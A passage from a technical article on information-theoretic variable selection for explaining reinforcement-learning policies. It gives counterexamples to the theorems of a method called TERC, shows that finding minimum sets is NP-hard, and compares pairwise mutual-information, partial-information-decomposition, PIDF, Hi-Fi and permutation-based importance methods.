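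Theorem 1 is the converse. It states that if there is no constrained redundancy, $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ is a minimum set. This is false, and three copies are enough to show it. Let the action be a fair coin flip and let the state consist of three exact duplicates of it, $a$, $c$ and $d$. All three scores are zero, so $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ is empty and the full bit is missing. Yet no two groups meet the definition:

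- If the groups are $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$, removing both costs nothing, because $d$ remains.
- If the groups are $\{a,c\}$ and $\{d\}$, removing both does cost 1 bit, but $a$ isn't needed in its own group, because $c$ supplies the same information.

Every other choice of groups fails in one of these two ways. The proof goes wrong where Westphal and colleagues extend the argument from two variables to three. They conclude that three variables must be redundant with each other, but their definition covers only pairs of groups.

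The theorem holds without the extra requirement. If the naive approach loses information, then removing the zero-scoring variables from the full set one at a time must raise the uncertainty at some point. Let $t$ be the variable whose removal first raises it, and let $P$ be the set of variables removed before $t$. Removing $P$ alone doesn't raise the uncertainty, and neither does removing $t$ alone, since its score is zero. Removing both does, so $P$ and $\{t\}$ are redundant in the sense that allows unneeded members. With three copies, $P$ is $\{a,c\}$ and $t$ is $d$.

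A variable has a positive score exactly when the remaining variables aren't sufficient, so the naive approach's set $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ contains exactly the variables that appear in every sufficient set. If $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ is itself sufficient, it is the only irreducible set and the only minimum set. If there are two or more irreducible sets, $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ contains only the variables they all share, which don't predict the action as well as the full state does.

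So the naive approach works if and only if the action has a single irreducible set, also called a Markov boundary. The intersection property guarantees this, but exact copies violate that property because each copy is irrelevant given the other, while the pair together is relevant. If a policy depends on ten independent quantities and the state contains two copies of each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally correct minimum sets.

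An analyst can check which situation applies by comparing $H(A|\mathcal{X}_\Phi)$ with $H(A|\mathcal{X})$. If the two are equal, the search is over.

### Algorithm 1 searches over groups

For states where the naive approach fails, Westphal and colleagues give two algorithms. Algorithm 1 starts with the naive set and tries to restore the missing information:

1. Select every variable with a positive removal score.
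2. List every non-empty group of the variables left over.
3. Go through the list until a group reduces the uncertainty about the action when it joins the selected variables.
4. Look through the rest of the list for alternatives to that group. A group counts as an alternative if it gives the same reduction, and if adding both groups together gives no more than adding one.
5. Add the smallest of these interchangeable groups to the selection.
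6. Continue through the list in the same way.

If $m$ variables have a score of zero, there are $2^m - 1$ groups, and the algorithm also has to compare many of them with each other. In the 50-number version of the Secret Key Game, only three numbers matter, so the other 47 would produce about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ groups. Westphal and colleagues accept that the algorithm needs too much computation for practical use and present it because it is guaranteed to return a minimum set (Theorem 2).

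That guarantee fails too, as the earlier example of an action with four equally likely values, and so 2 bits of entropy, shows. Let $a$ be a copy of the action and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be its two binary digits. The minimum set is $\{a\}$. All three scores are zero, so the algorithm starts with an empty selection. Suppose that $\{b_1\}$ comes first in the list. It reduces the uncertainty by 1 bit, and no other group supplies exactly that bit, so the algorithm selects $b_1$. Both $a$ and $b_2$ can supply the remaining bit, and each is a single variable, so the algorithm picks either one. The result is $\{b_1,b_2\}$ or $\{b_1,a\}$. Both are larger than the minimum, and $\{b_1,a\}$ can be reduced, since $a$ makes $b_1$ unnecessary.

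The problem is step 3, which accepts any group that supplies *some* of the missing information. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that such a group supplies all of it. If $\{a\}$ happens to come before the single digits, the algorithm gives the right answer.

A simpler search does have the promised guarantee. Every sufficient set contains $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$, so one can start there and try adding each remaining variable alone, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on, stopping at the first sufficient set. No smaller set can be sufficient, because the search would already have found it. The number of tests still grows exponentially in the worst case, but it is modest when only a few variables are missing. With 47 remaining variables, trying every single variable and every pair takes 1,128 tests.

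### Algorithm 2 deletes variables one at a time

Like the naive approach, Algorithm 2 tests each variable once, but when a variable scores zero, the algorithm deletes it immediately and calculates later scores without it.

In the four-variable example, the algorithm tests $X_1$ first. Because $X_4$ is still present, $X_1$ scores zero and the algorithm removes it, followed by $X_2$ and $X_3$. By the time it tests $X_4$, no duplicate remains, so the score of $X_4$ has risen from zero to 1 bit and the algorithm keeps it, returning $\{X_4\}$. Testing in the reverse order would return $\{X_1\}$, so the order of testing determines which copy is kept, regardless of which one the agent's network reads.

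The algorithm needs $N$ tests for $N$ variables. Westphal and colleagues contrast this with methods that choose the best variable to add or remove at every step. A method that rescores all the remaining variables each time may need up to $N(N+1)/2$ tests, or 1,275 for 50 variables.

With exact scores, the output of Algorithm 2 is always irreducible, whatever redundancy the state contains. The proof has two parts.

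*The output is sufficient.* The algorithm deletes a variable only if doing so leaves the uncertainty about the action unchanged, so the uncertainty is still $H(A|\mathcal{X})$ after any number of deletions.

*No variable in the output can go.* Let $S$ be the output and let $X_j$ be one of its variables. When the algorithm tested $X_j$, the current set $T$ contained everything in $S$ and perhaps more. The algorithm kept $X_j$ because $H(A|T_{\setminus j}) > H(A|\mathcal{X})$. Later deletions can only have made the loss of $X_j$ harder to replace, since an observer with fewer variables is never less uncertain:

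$$H(A|S_{\setminus j}) \ge H(A|T_{\setminus j}) > H(A|\mathcal{X}) = H(A|S).$$

So removing $X_j$ from the output would lose information, which means one pass through the variables is enough.

Westphal and colleagues instead consider two redundant groups of equal size and claim that the algorithm deletes all of one group and keeps all of the other, but it can also keep some variables from each. Suppose the state contains the digits $b_1$ and $b_2$ and a duplicate of each, $b_1'$ and $b_2'$. If the algorithm tests $b_1$ and then $b_2'$, it deletes both and ends with $\{b_2,b_1'\}$, one variable from each group. The output is still irreducible and has the right size, so the mistake is harmless in this case.

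The proof above depends on exact scores, but in practice an analyst deletes variables whose scores fall below some small threshold. By the chain rule, the total information lost is the sum of the scores the variables had when each was deleted. Deleting forty variables with scores of 0.01 bits each would lose 0.4 bits.

### Is the result also a minimum set?

Algorithm 2 can return an irreducible set that is larger than the minimum. If the state consists of $a$ and the digits $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the algorithm tests $a$ first, it deletes $a$ because the digits can replace it. It then has to keep both digits, although $a$ alone would have been enough.

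Westphal and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming Condition 1, which rules out constrained redundancy between groups of different sizes. Theorem 3 states that Algorithm 2 returns a minimum set whenever Condition 1 holds. In the three-variable example, $\{a\}$ and $\{b_1,b_2\}$ are redundant groups of different sizes, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

Now add one more variable, $c$, an exact copy of $a$. Testing the variables in the order $a$, $c$, $b_1$, $b_2$ gives the following result:

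| Variable tested | Variables left without it | Uncertainty without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $c$, $b_1$, $b_2$ | 0 bits | Delete |
| $c$ | $b_1$, $b_2$ | 0 bits | Delete |
| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | 1 bit | Keep |
| $b_2$ | $b_1$ | 1 bit | Keep |

The output is again $\{b_1,b_2\}$, although $\{a\}$ or $\{c\}$ would be enough. This time Condition 1 holds, at least as written in the preprint's formula.

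No two groups of variables, whatever their sizes, satisfy the definition of constrained redundancy. Removing both groups must lose information, so together they must contain $a$, $c$ and at least one digit. But each member of a group must also be needed when the other group is removed. Because $a$ alone determines the action, a group that contains $a$ can only be $\{a\}$. By the same reasoning, a group that contains $c$ can only be $\{c\}$. These two groups contain no digit, so removing both loses no information. Condition 1 therefore holds, and by Theorem 3 the algorithm should return a minimum set, but it returns two variables instead of one.

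As in Theorem 1, this happens because the definition compares two alternatives at a time, and a third hides the redundancy between the other two. Adding a duplicate variable to the state makes the problem harder, yet a condition that was violated before is now satisfied.

Before the formula, Westphal and colleagues describe a stronger assumption, that no two sets of different sizes provide indistinguishable information about the action. This excludes the counterexample, because $\{a\}$ and $\{b_1,b_2\}$ differ in size but provide indistinguishable information. Taken literally, however, it also excludes nearly every state of interest. For example, if the state contains a useful variable and a random number, the useful variable alone provides the same information as the two together.

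The theorem requires all irreducible sets to have the same size. If they do, every irreducible set is a minimum set. Algorithm 2 is proven to return an irreducible set, so it would then return a minimum set.

These counterexamples apply to the theorems as stated in the 2024 preprint. The abstract of the 2026 paper by Westphal and colleagues makes the weaker claim that the algorithm provably excludes variables that do not affect the policy. That claim can hold for Algorithm 2 if it means that no unnecessary variable remains in the output. The abstract does not mention a smallest possible set, and the proof of irreducibility does not show that the output is one.

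Westphal and colleagues say that Condition 1 holds in many practical situations and in all their experiments. It is most likely to fail when the state includes quantities derived from other variables. For example, an angle recorded alongside its sine and cosine has the same structure as $a$ with its two digits. So does the earlier Cart Pole example, in which the pole's angle can be replaced by the positions of the cart and the pole's tip.

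The result also depends on the order of testing. With $a$, $c$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, the algorithm returns the two digits only if it tests $a$ and $c$ before either digit, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. Without $c$, it returns them in 2 of 6 orders. More generally, suppose one variable encodes $k$ independent digits that the state also records separately, and the policy uses all of them. If the order is random, the algorithm has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of testing the encoding variable first and returning $k$ variables instead of one. For ten digits, that chance is about 9%.

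A precaution that takes little computation is to run the algorithm several times, testing the variables in a random order each time, and keep the smallest result. Some order always leads to a minimum set. If the algorithm first tests every variable outside a minimum set, it deletes them all, because the variables in the set make them redundant. But a limited number of runs may not include any such order.

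### How hard is it to find a minimum set?

Finding an irreducible set takes $N$ tests. Finding a minimum set is much harder, even for an analyst who knows all the probabilities exactly.

Østergaard faces a related problem in choosing which of many time series carry redundant information to a target. He notes that considering all possible subsets has exponential complexity, though a faster method than exhaustive search might exist. In one part of his procedure, he looks for the smallest group of series that accounts for a given share of the total transfer entropy. Because this total is the sum of the individual values, he can sort the series from highest to lowest and take them from the top until they reach that share.

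Sorting works there because each series contributes a fixed amount to the sum. Two duplicates would both count in full, which suits someone looking for redundancy. But in a sufficient set, a variable's contribution depends on which others are present, so no fixed ranking can solve the problem.

A comparison with a classic computer science problem shows that no general shortcut is likely. Suppose a vehicle can meet any of several hazards, but only one at a time, and its policy is to brake whenever there is a hazard. Each state variable is a sensor that reads 1 if it detects the hazard and 0 otherwise. Different sensors detect different hazards, and together they detect them all.

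A set of sensors is sufficient exactly when every hazard triggers at least one of them. If some hazard triggers none, the readings are the same as on a clear road, and an observer can't tell whether the vehicle will brake. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore a *set cover* problem, and any set-cover problem can be written as a policy of this kind.

Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a set cover of a given size exists is NP-complete. An efficient method for finding minimum sets would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. An approximate method is to repeatedly choose the sensor that detects the most hazards not yet covered. This gives a cover at most about $\ln n$ times the size of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of hazards. No efficient method can guarantee a substantially better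 factor unless P = NP.

The sensor problem also shows that Algorithm 2 can miss the minimum without any duplicates in the state. Consider four hazards and five sensors:

| Sensor | Hazards detected |
|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 and 2 |
| $s_2$ | 3 and 4 |
| $s_3$ | 1 and 3 |
| $s_4$ | 2 |
| $s_5$ | 4 |

Sensors $s_1$ and $s_2$ together cover every hazard. If the algorithm tests them first, it deletes $s_1$, because $s_3$ and $s_4$ cover hazards 1 and 2, and then deletes $s_2$, because $s_3$ and $s_5$ cover hazards 3 and 4. It then has to keep $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$.

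These are worst-case results, and many reinforcement-learning states are small. Ten variables have only 1,023 non-empty subsets, so with exact probabilities a computer can check them all. For larger states, the naive approach gives a lower bound. Every sufficient set contains $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$, so a minimum set has at least as many variables as $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$, and at least one more if $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ is not sufficient. Suppose six variables have positive scores but are not sufficient together, and Algorithm 2 returns seven. No set of six can be sufficient, so seven is the minimum. If Algorithm 2 returns twelve, the minimum could be anywhere from seven to twelve, and finding it requires a further search.

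## What do pairwise mutual-information methods miss?

Sequential deletion starts with every variable and removes those that the others can replace. Most selection methods based on mutual information instead start with an empty set and keep adding the variable with the highest score. To keep the calculations small, they score each candidate alone or alongside one other variable at a time. These *pairwise methods* can miss *synergy*, which is information about the action that appears only when an observer knows several variables together. For example, a house's latitude or longitude alone reveals little about its price, but together they give its location, which affects the price.

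### Ranking variables and penalising repetition

The simplest pairwise method calculates $I(X_i;A)$ for every state variable and keeps the variables with the highest values. It does not account for redundancy between them. Suppose two independent fair bits, $X_1$ and $X_3$, determine which of four actions an agent takes, and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$. Each variable has 1 bit of mutual information with the action, so an analyst who keeps two may choose $X_1$ and $X_2$ and lose half of the information.

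*Max-relevance min-redundancy* selection (mRMR), which dates from 2005, subtracts a penalty for repetition. If $S$ is the set of variables selected so far and $n$ is their number, the score of a candidate $X_k$ is

$$J(X_k) = I(X_k;A) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{X_j \in S} I(X_k;X_j).$$

mRMR scores each candidate by its relevance minus its average mutual information with the variables already selected. Once $X_1$ is selected, its copy scores $1 - 1 = 0$ and $X_3$ scores $1 - 0 = 1$, so mRMR picks $X_3$.

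The penalty is sometimes exactly right. Suppose two sensors each match the agent's action on 90% of steps, and their errors are independent. Each sensor has a relevance of 0.531 bits, and the two share 0.320 bits. After the first is selected, the second scores 0.531 − 0.320 = 0.211 bits, which is the information it adds about the action once the first is known.

In other cases the penalty makes mRMR rank a variable the policy uses below noise. Suppose a reading $X_1$ is the sum of two independent fair bits, one giving the direction a pole leans and the other an offset $X_2$ that the state also records. The policy subtracts the offset, so its action is $A = X_1 - X_2$. The offset alone is independent of the action but shares 0.5 bits with the reading, so its mRMR score after $X_1$ is selected is $-0.5$. An unrelated random number would score zero, so mRMR would choose it over the offset, even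 though the offset would remove the last 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the action.

Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, work out what such scores leave out. They start from the probability that a model assigns to the recorded targets when it sees only the selected variables. For an ideal model, making this probability as large as possible means leaving as little information as possible in the discarded variables. The best candidate at each step is then the one with the largest conditional mutual information, which expands to

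$$I(X_k;A|S) = I(X_k;A) - I(X_k;S) + I(X_k;S|A).$$

For the offset, the right-hand side is $0 - 0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ bits. The last term, which mRMR lacks, measures how strongly the candidate and the selected variables depend on each other given the action. Two correlated variables can both be worth keeping if this term is large.

The exact expression becomes hard to estimate as $S$ grows, so pairwise methods replace the group $S$ with its members, taken one at a time:

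$$J(X_k) = I(X_k;A) - \beta\sum_{X_j \in S} I(X_k;X_j) + \gamma\sum_{X_j \in S} I(X_k;X_j|A).$$

Brown and colleagues show that several published methods differ only in the two weights:

| Method | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Assumption about pairs of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by $I(X_i;A)$ | 0 | 0 | Independent, both overall and given the action |
| mRMR | $1/n$ | 0 | Independent given the action |
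| Joint mutual information (JMI) | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | Dependence counts for less as the set grows |
| Conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE) | 1 | 1 | None |

All four methods also assume that the selected variables are independent of one another given the candidate, and also given both the candidate and the action. This assumption rules out higher-order interactions. The 2005 paper on mRMR claimed that its score was equivalent to the exact one, but Brown and colleagues show that it is not.

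JMI has a simpler form that selects the same variables. For each selected variable $X_j$, it measures $I(X_k,X_j;A)$, the information that $X_j$ and the candidate $X_k$ together provide about $A$, and adds up the results. Conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM) takes the smallest value of $I(X_k;A|X_j)$ over the selected variables, so a candidate scores well only if no single selected variable makes it redundant. JMI, CIFE and CMIM can detect synergy between two state variables, but none of them has a term that involves three state variables.

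### When three variables matter only together

Suppose a policy takes action 1 when three independent fair bits are all equal and action 0 otherwise. Two of the eight combinations lead to action 1, so its probability is one quarter and $H(A) = 0.811$ bits. Knowing any one bit leaves that probability unchanged, so each bit alone has zero mutual information with the action. Knowing two bits determines the action if they differ and leaves both actions equally likely if they match. The average remaining uncertainty is then 0.5 bits, so any two of the variables together provide 0.311 bits of information about the action.

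A policy based on *exclusive or* (XOR) is harder still. It takes action 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. An observer who knows any two bits still has only an even chance of guessing the action, because the third bit can always change it.

| | All-equal policy | Three-way XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Information from one bit | 0 | 0 |
| Information from two bits | 0.311 bits | 0 |
| Information from all three bits | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
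| Removal score of each bit | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

Simple ranking and mRMR give every bit a score of zero under both policies, the same as an unrelated random number. JMI does better on the all-equal policy once one of the three bits is in the set, because each of the others then scores 0.311 while a random number scores zero. But the first choice is arbitrary, since every variable starts with a score of zero. If an irrelevant variable goes in first, JMI can still recover if it later happens to add one of the three bits, but CMIM can't, because it uses each variable's minimum score across the selected variables, and conditioning on the irrelevant one gives every remaining bit a score of zero. Under the XOR policy, all these pairwise scores are zero whichever variables are already in the set.

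CIFE, by contrast, can overstate how much a variable adds. With two of the bits selected under the all-equal policy, it gives the third a score of $0.311 + 0.311 = 0.622$ bits, although the third bit adds only 0.5 bits. Its three scores sum to 0.933 bits, more than the entropy of the action. CIFE counts the third bit's pairings with each selected bit as separate sources of information because it assumes that the selected bits are independent given the third bit and the action. They are actually dependent, since if the action and the third bit are both 0, the other two bits can't both be 0.

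Replacing the pairwise scores with the exact $I(X_k;A|S)$ does not solve the problem if the search starts with $S$ empty. Every score is zero at the first step, so a search that stops when no candidate adds information selects nothing. An analyst could force it to continue by picking a variable at random, but if three of 50 variables matter, the first pick is useful only 6% of the time. Under the all-equal policy, one useful pick is enough for the other two bits to score above zero. Under XOR, the third bit scores above zero only after two useful picks, and the chance that the first two random picks are both useful is about 0.2%.

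Backward removal does not stall, because it starts with all the variables, which leave no uncertainty about the action. Removing any one of the three bits raises the uncertainty by 0.5 bits under the all-equal policy and by 1 bit under XOR, so the algorithm keeps all three. It deletes the irrelevant variables regardless of the order in which it tests them.

The scores are exactly zero only when the bits are perfectly balanced. If each bit is 1 on 60% of steps, a single bit gives 0.036 bits of information about the all-equal action, while its removal score is 0.505 bits. A ranking would then place the three bits above random numbers if data were unlimited, but with a finite data set, an estimate of 0.036 bits may be hard to tell from noise, and a variable with a weak individual effect could easily rank higher.

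### Where pairwise methods do well

Pairwise methods can work with far fewer samples than methods that score many variables together, because they need only small tables of probabilities. If an analyst divides each variable into five ranges and there are two actions, a table for two variables and the action has 50 cells. A table for ten variables and the action has about 19.5 million, most of which would be empty in any realistic data set.

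They have also performed well in classification. Brown and colleagues compared nine criteria on 15 data sets, giving the selected variables to a classifier that predicts the majority label of the three nearest examples. JMI had the best average rank for accuracy, at 2.6, followed by mRMR at 3.6. Simple ranking averaged 5.4 and CIFE 5.9. Dividing the penalty by $n$ mattered more than including the term with $\gamma$. Without the division, the penalty grows with the set until it outweighs relevance, and the method starts choosing variables merely because they differ from those already selected. Simple ranking was the most stable method, choosing the most similar sets when the researchers resampled the data.

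Additive effects suit these methods. If a continuous action is a weighted sum of independent variables plus noise, every variable with a non-zero weight has positive mutual information with the action, so a ranking finds them all. Independence also gives a more general guarantee. When $X_i$ is independent of the other state variables, knowing them can't reduce what it reveals about the action:

$$I(X_i;A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i}) \ge I(X_i;A).$$

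When state variables are independent, a positive pairwise score implies a positive removal score. A ranking computed from exact probabilities can therefore miss a useful variable, but it never gives an unnecessary one a positive score. When variables are correlated, an unnecessary variable can also score above zero. In the coin-flip example, the sensor that the policy ignored shared 0.531 bits with the action.

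### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, makes the comparison between pairwise and removal scores more precise. It splits the information that two sources supply about a target into four parts: what only the first source supplies ($U_1$), what only the second supplies ($U_2$), what either could supply ($R$, the redundancy) and what only the combination supplies ($Y$, the synergy). They must satisfy

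$$I(X_1;A) = U_1 + R,$$
$$I(X_2;A) = U_2 + R,$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;A) = U_1 + U_2 + R + Y.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives $I(X_1;A|X_2) = U_1 + Y$. The second source can be a group of variables, here all the state variables except $X_1$. The removal score is then unique information plus synergy, while the pairwise score is unique information plus redundancy. Pairwise ranking therefore counts information that other variables also provide and misses information that $X_1$ provides only in combination with them, and the removal score does the reverse.

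Under the all-equal policy, one bit alone gives no information about the action, so its unique and redundant parts are both zero and its removal score of 0.5 bits is entirely synergy. Similarly, all 0.5 bits of the offset's score in $A = X_1 - X_2$ come from its use in correcting the reading.

Usually the split is less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Consider a vehicle that brakes only when an obstacle is near *and* the vehicle is moving fast, with each condition true on half the steps, independently of the other. Each condition alone supplies 0.311 bits and the two together supply 0.811. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work out how far the parts can vary without any of them becoming negative:

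| | Redundancy | Unique to each condition | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least redundancy | 0 | 0.311 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Most redundancy | 0.311 bits | 0 | 0.5 bits |

Published definitions fall at both ends of this range and in between, and one gives a redundancy of 0.082 bits. The removal score is 0.5 bits in every case, because a definition that assigns less information to the unique part assigns equally more to the synergy. TERC's test therefore does not depend on which definition of redundancy is correct, but an analyst who wants to describe *how* a variable contributes has to choose a definition. Van Santen and colleagues also prove that all non-negative decompositions agree when one source supplies no information alone, as in the all-equal example, or adds nothing to the other source.

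Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2023), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, build a selection method on this framework. They define a candidate's relevance as its unique information plus its synergy with the variables already selected. This sum equals the conditional mutual information $I(X_k;A|S)$, so selecting variables does not require a decomposition. The method adds one variable at a time, and the decomposition shows how much of each variable's contribution was unique and how much was synergistic. To calculate these parts, they use the BROJA definition, named after its authors' initials. It defines unique information as the smallest conditional mutual information possible when each source's joint distribution with the target is held fixed.

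The argument for using conditional rather than unconditional mutual information is convincing, but forward selection limits the benefit of conditioning. The score measures a candidate variable's synergy only with variables already selected, so it can't detect any synergy when choosing the first variable.

### Three numbers for every variable

A full decomposition is infeasible for more than a few variables, since with eight inputs and one target it already has more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ parts. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, propose a summary that takes less computation, called Partial Information Decomposition of Features (PIDF). The same researchers developed TERC, and PIDF is partly meant to address TERC's difficulty with redundant groups of different sizes.

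Let $M_i$ be the most information that $X_i$ can add about the action, over every possible group of other variables that an observer might already know. PIDF gives each variable three numbers:

- its mutual information, $I(X_i;A)$;
- its *feature-wise synergy*, $M_i - I(X_i;A)$, which is the most that other variables can increase its contribution;
- its *feature-wise redundancy*, $M_i - \Phi_i$, which is the amount by which its contribution falls short of the maximum when the observer knows all the others.

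The removal score $\Phi_i$ therefore equals mutual information plus synergy minus redundancy. Now suppose that the state for the all-equal policy also contains a copy of $X_1$ and a random number:

| Variable | Mutual information | Synergy | Redundancy | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and its copy | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Random number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

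PIDF distinguishes the copied bit from the random number, which the removal score alone cannot do, so it is more useful than TERC for describing the state. In California house-price data, it identified the synergy between latitude and longitude and showed that distance from the ocean was redundant with longitude.

PIDF avoids an exponential-time search over every group for $M_i$ by starting from all the other variables and discarding those that reduce the contribution of $X_i$, beginning with the ones that share the most information with $X_i$. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables. Westphal and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that variables never reveal more about another variable together than they do separately. This assumption fails in one of their own test cases, where the inputs are two fair bits and their sum, and the target is also the sum.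 Each bit alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the sum, but the two together provide 1.5.

PIDF can also select variables. It first takes every variable with a positive removal score, as the naive approach in the previous section does. It then goes through the rest in descending order of $M_i$ and adds each one that shares no information with the variables already selected. The PIDF paper compares this procedure with three others on eight small artificial data sets. PIDF found the best set on all eight, TERC on seven, the method of Wollstadt and colleagues on five, and permutation importance, which measures the damage from shuffling a variable, on three.

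The method of Wollstadt and colleagues selected no variables on a two-way XOR or on two versions of the all-equal policy with copied bits, as one would expect of forward selection. TERC failed on the data set with the sum, where it kept the two bits and discarded the sum, which could have replaced them both. Forward selection succeeded there because the sum is the most informative variable at the first step.

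PIDF's selection rule can fail, despite its perfect result. For example, an agent could have four actions, each encoded as two bits, where one bit copies a fair bit $s$ and the other copies $c$, which agrees with $s$ on 90% of steps. If the state contains $s$, $c$ and a copy of $c$, only $s$ has a positive removal score, so PIDF selects it first. It then rejects both versions of $c$ because they share information with $s$, and loses 0.469 bits of information about the action. Sequential deletion would keep $s$ and one version of $c$.

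The published rule's second pass also adds any random number that is independent of everything else, because such a number shares no information with any selected variable. This flaw matters for reinforcement learning. None of the eight data sets contains such a variable. Requiring $M_i$ to be greater than zero would fix this flaw, but not the problem with $c$.

### Best and worst contexts

A related group of methods measures a variable in the contexts where it helps least and most. Stramaglia, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling high-order effects in the transfer entropy*, applied this idea to time series. Written for a state variable and an action, the three parts are

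$$U_i = \min_W I(X_i;A|W),$$
$$R_i = I(X_i;A) - U_i,$$
$$Y_i = \max_W I(X_i;A|W) - I(X_i;A),$$

where $W$ is any group of the other variables, including the empty one. $U_i$ is the unique part, $R_i$ the redundant part and $Y_i$ the synergistic part. They add up to the variable's largest possible contribution.

In one example, two random processes feed a third, which drives a fourth. The transfer entropy from the first process to the fourth is 0.46 bits if the observer knows nothing about the other two. It falls to zero if the observer knows both of them, because the third process relays the whole signal. But it rises to 1.80 bits if the observer knows only the second process, which otherwise acts as noise. The first process therefore has no unique information, 0.46 bits of redundancy and 1.34 bits of synergy. An analyst choosing predictors could drop it on the basis of a removal test, but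 one studying how the system works would also need the redundancy and synergy.

*Hi-Fi*, short for "high-order effects in feature importance", extends the approach to ordinary prediction. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) introduced it, replacing conditional mutual information with the reduction in prediction error. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) calculates the parts for individual data points instead of averaging over a whole data set. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applies a similar split to components inside a model. Its unique part can be negative because adding a component sometimes makes predictions worse.

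*Information-theoretic quantification of high-order feature effects in classification problems* (Lazic, Barà and colleagues, 2026) presents the version closest to the problem of explaining a policy. The method returns to conditional mutual information and handles continuous variables with a discrete target, as in Cart Pole. To avoid trying every $W$, it adds one conditioning variable at a time. It keeps a variable only if its effect exceeds 95% of the effects obtained by randomly shuffling that variable.

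Like forward selection, this search can stop too early. Under the XOR policy, no single conditioning variable raises the information that $X_1$ provides, so the search ends immediately and finds no synergy. It succeeds on the all-equal policy, where adding $X_2$ raises that information to 0.311 bits and then adding $X_3$ raises it to 0.5 bits. PIDF searches backwards from the full set and finds the synergy in both cases.

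Hi-Fi and PIDF define synergy identically but measure redundancy from different starting points. PIDF measures how far a variable's contribution falls from its largest value, while Hi-Fi measures how far it falls from what the variable contributes on its own. Under the all-equal policy with a copy of $X_1$, Hi-Fi assigns each of the four variables 0.5 bits of synergy and no redundancy, because each contributes nothing on its own and its contribution cannot fall below zero. Hi-Fi therefore would not show an analyst that $X_1$ is dispensable and $X_2$ is not.

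### Permutation and ultra-marginal importance

*Permutation importance* uses a trained model instead of estimating information directly. An analyst trains a model to predict the action, shuffles the recorded values of one variable across steps, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If a model has learned the all-equal policy perfectly, shuffling $X_1$ lowers its accuracy from 100% to 75%. The method can therefore detect synergy if the model has learned it.

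How permutation importance treats copies of a variable depends on the model. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2022) explains that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, may use two copies equally often and divide the importance between them. It also explains that a lasso, a form of linear regression that favours few inputs, may give all the importance to one copy. In the tests of PIDF, permutation importance with a random forest kept all six variables when each of the three all-equal bits had one copy. When one bit had three copies, it selected only two variables and missed a necessary one, presumably because the forest had spread that bit's importance over four columns. *Conditional permutation importance*, a variant that takes the other variables into account when it shuffles, gives perfect copies zero importance, as the removal score does.

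Janssen and colleagues designed *ultra-marginal feature importance* (UMFI) to give copies equal and undiminished importance. It has three steps:

1. Transform the other variables so that they no longer carry any information about $X_i$, while losing as little other information as possible.
2. Measure how well the transformed variables predict the target.
3. Add $X_i$ and measure the improvement.

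The simplest transformation is linear regression, which subtracts from each other variable the part that $X_i$ predicts. An exact copy of $X_i$ becomes a constant, so it no longer carries the information that $X_i$ supplies. Under the all-equal policy with a copy of $X_1$, an exact calculation gives each of the four bits an importance of 0.5 bits. In a simulation by Janssen and colleagues, the target was the sum of two independent variables, and the data also included a near-copy of the first. UMFI with linear regression still gave the two original variables roughly equal importance.

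Equal importance is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to an outcome, but it doesn't produce a compact state. It can also hide the difference between a variable the policy uses and one that only resembles it. In the coin-flip example, with ideal preprocessing, step 1 for the 90% sensor leaves only a bit that records whether the sensor and $X_1$ disagree. That bit alone carries no information about the action, but combined with the sensor it determines $X_1$ exactly. The sensor's importance is therefore 1 bit, the same as $X_1$'s, although its removal score is zero.

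UMFI can also miss a variable that the policy uses. For the policy $A = X_1 - X_2$, linear regression removes the offset $X_2$ from the reading $X_1$, which leaves the action itself. Adding the offset in step 3 then improves nothing, so UMFI gives it zero importance even though the policy subtracts it at every step. Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI gives positive importance to every variable with a causal path to the target, but their proof assumes Gaussian data in which separate influences never cancel exactly. That second condition fails here because the offset's influence through the reading cancels its direct influence on the action.

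## How reliably can the scores be estimated from recorded behaviour?

The examples so far calculate scores from known probabilities. An analyst who has only a record of states and actions must estimate them, which is difficult because a removal score conditions on every other state variable. Suppose the tested variable and the action each have two values, and the other variables have 1,000 possible combinations. A record of 10,000 steps then contains about ten steps for each combination. In groups this small, even an irrelevant variable shows some association with the action by chance. Its true score is zero, but a score calculated directly from the counts averages about 0.07 bits. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (Kirkley, 2025) describes the same upward bias in transfer entropy when counts are sparse, and notes that the standard measure offers no clear way to assess statistical significance.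 Continuous variables such as a pole's angle are harder still, because exact values rarely repeat.

### A neural estimate of mutual information

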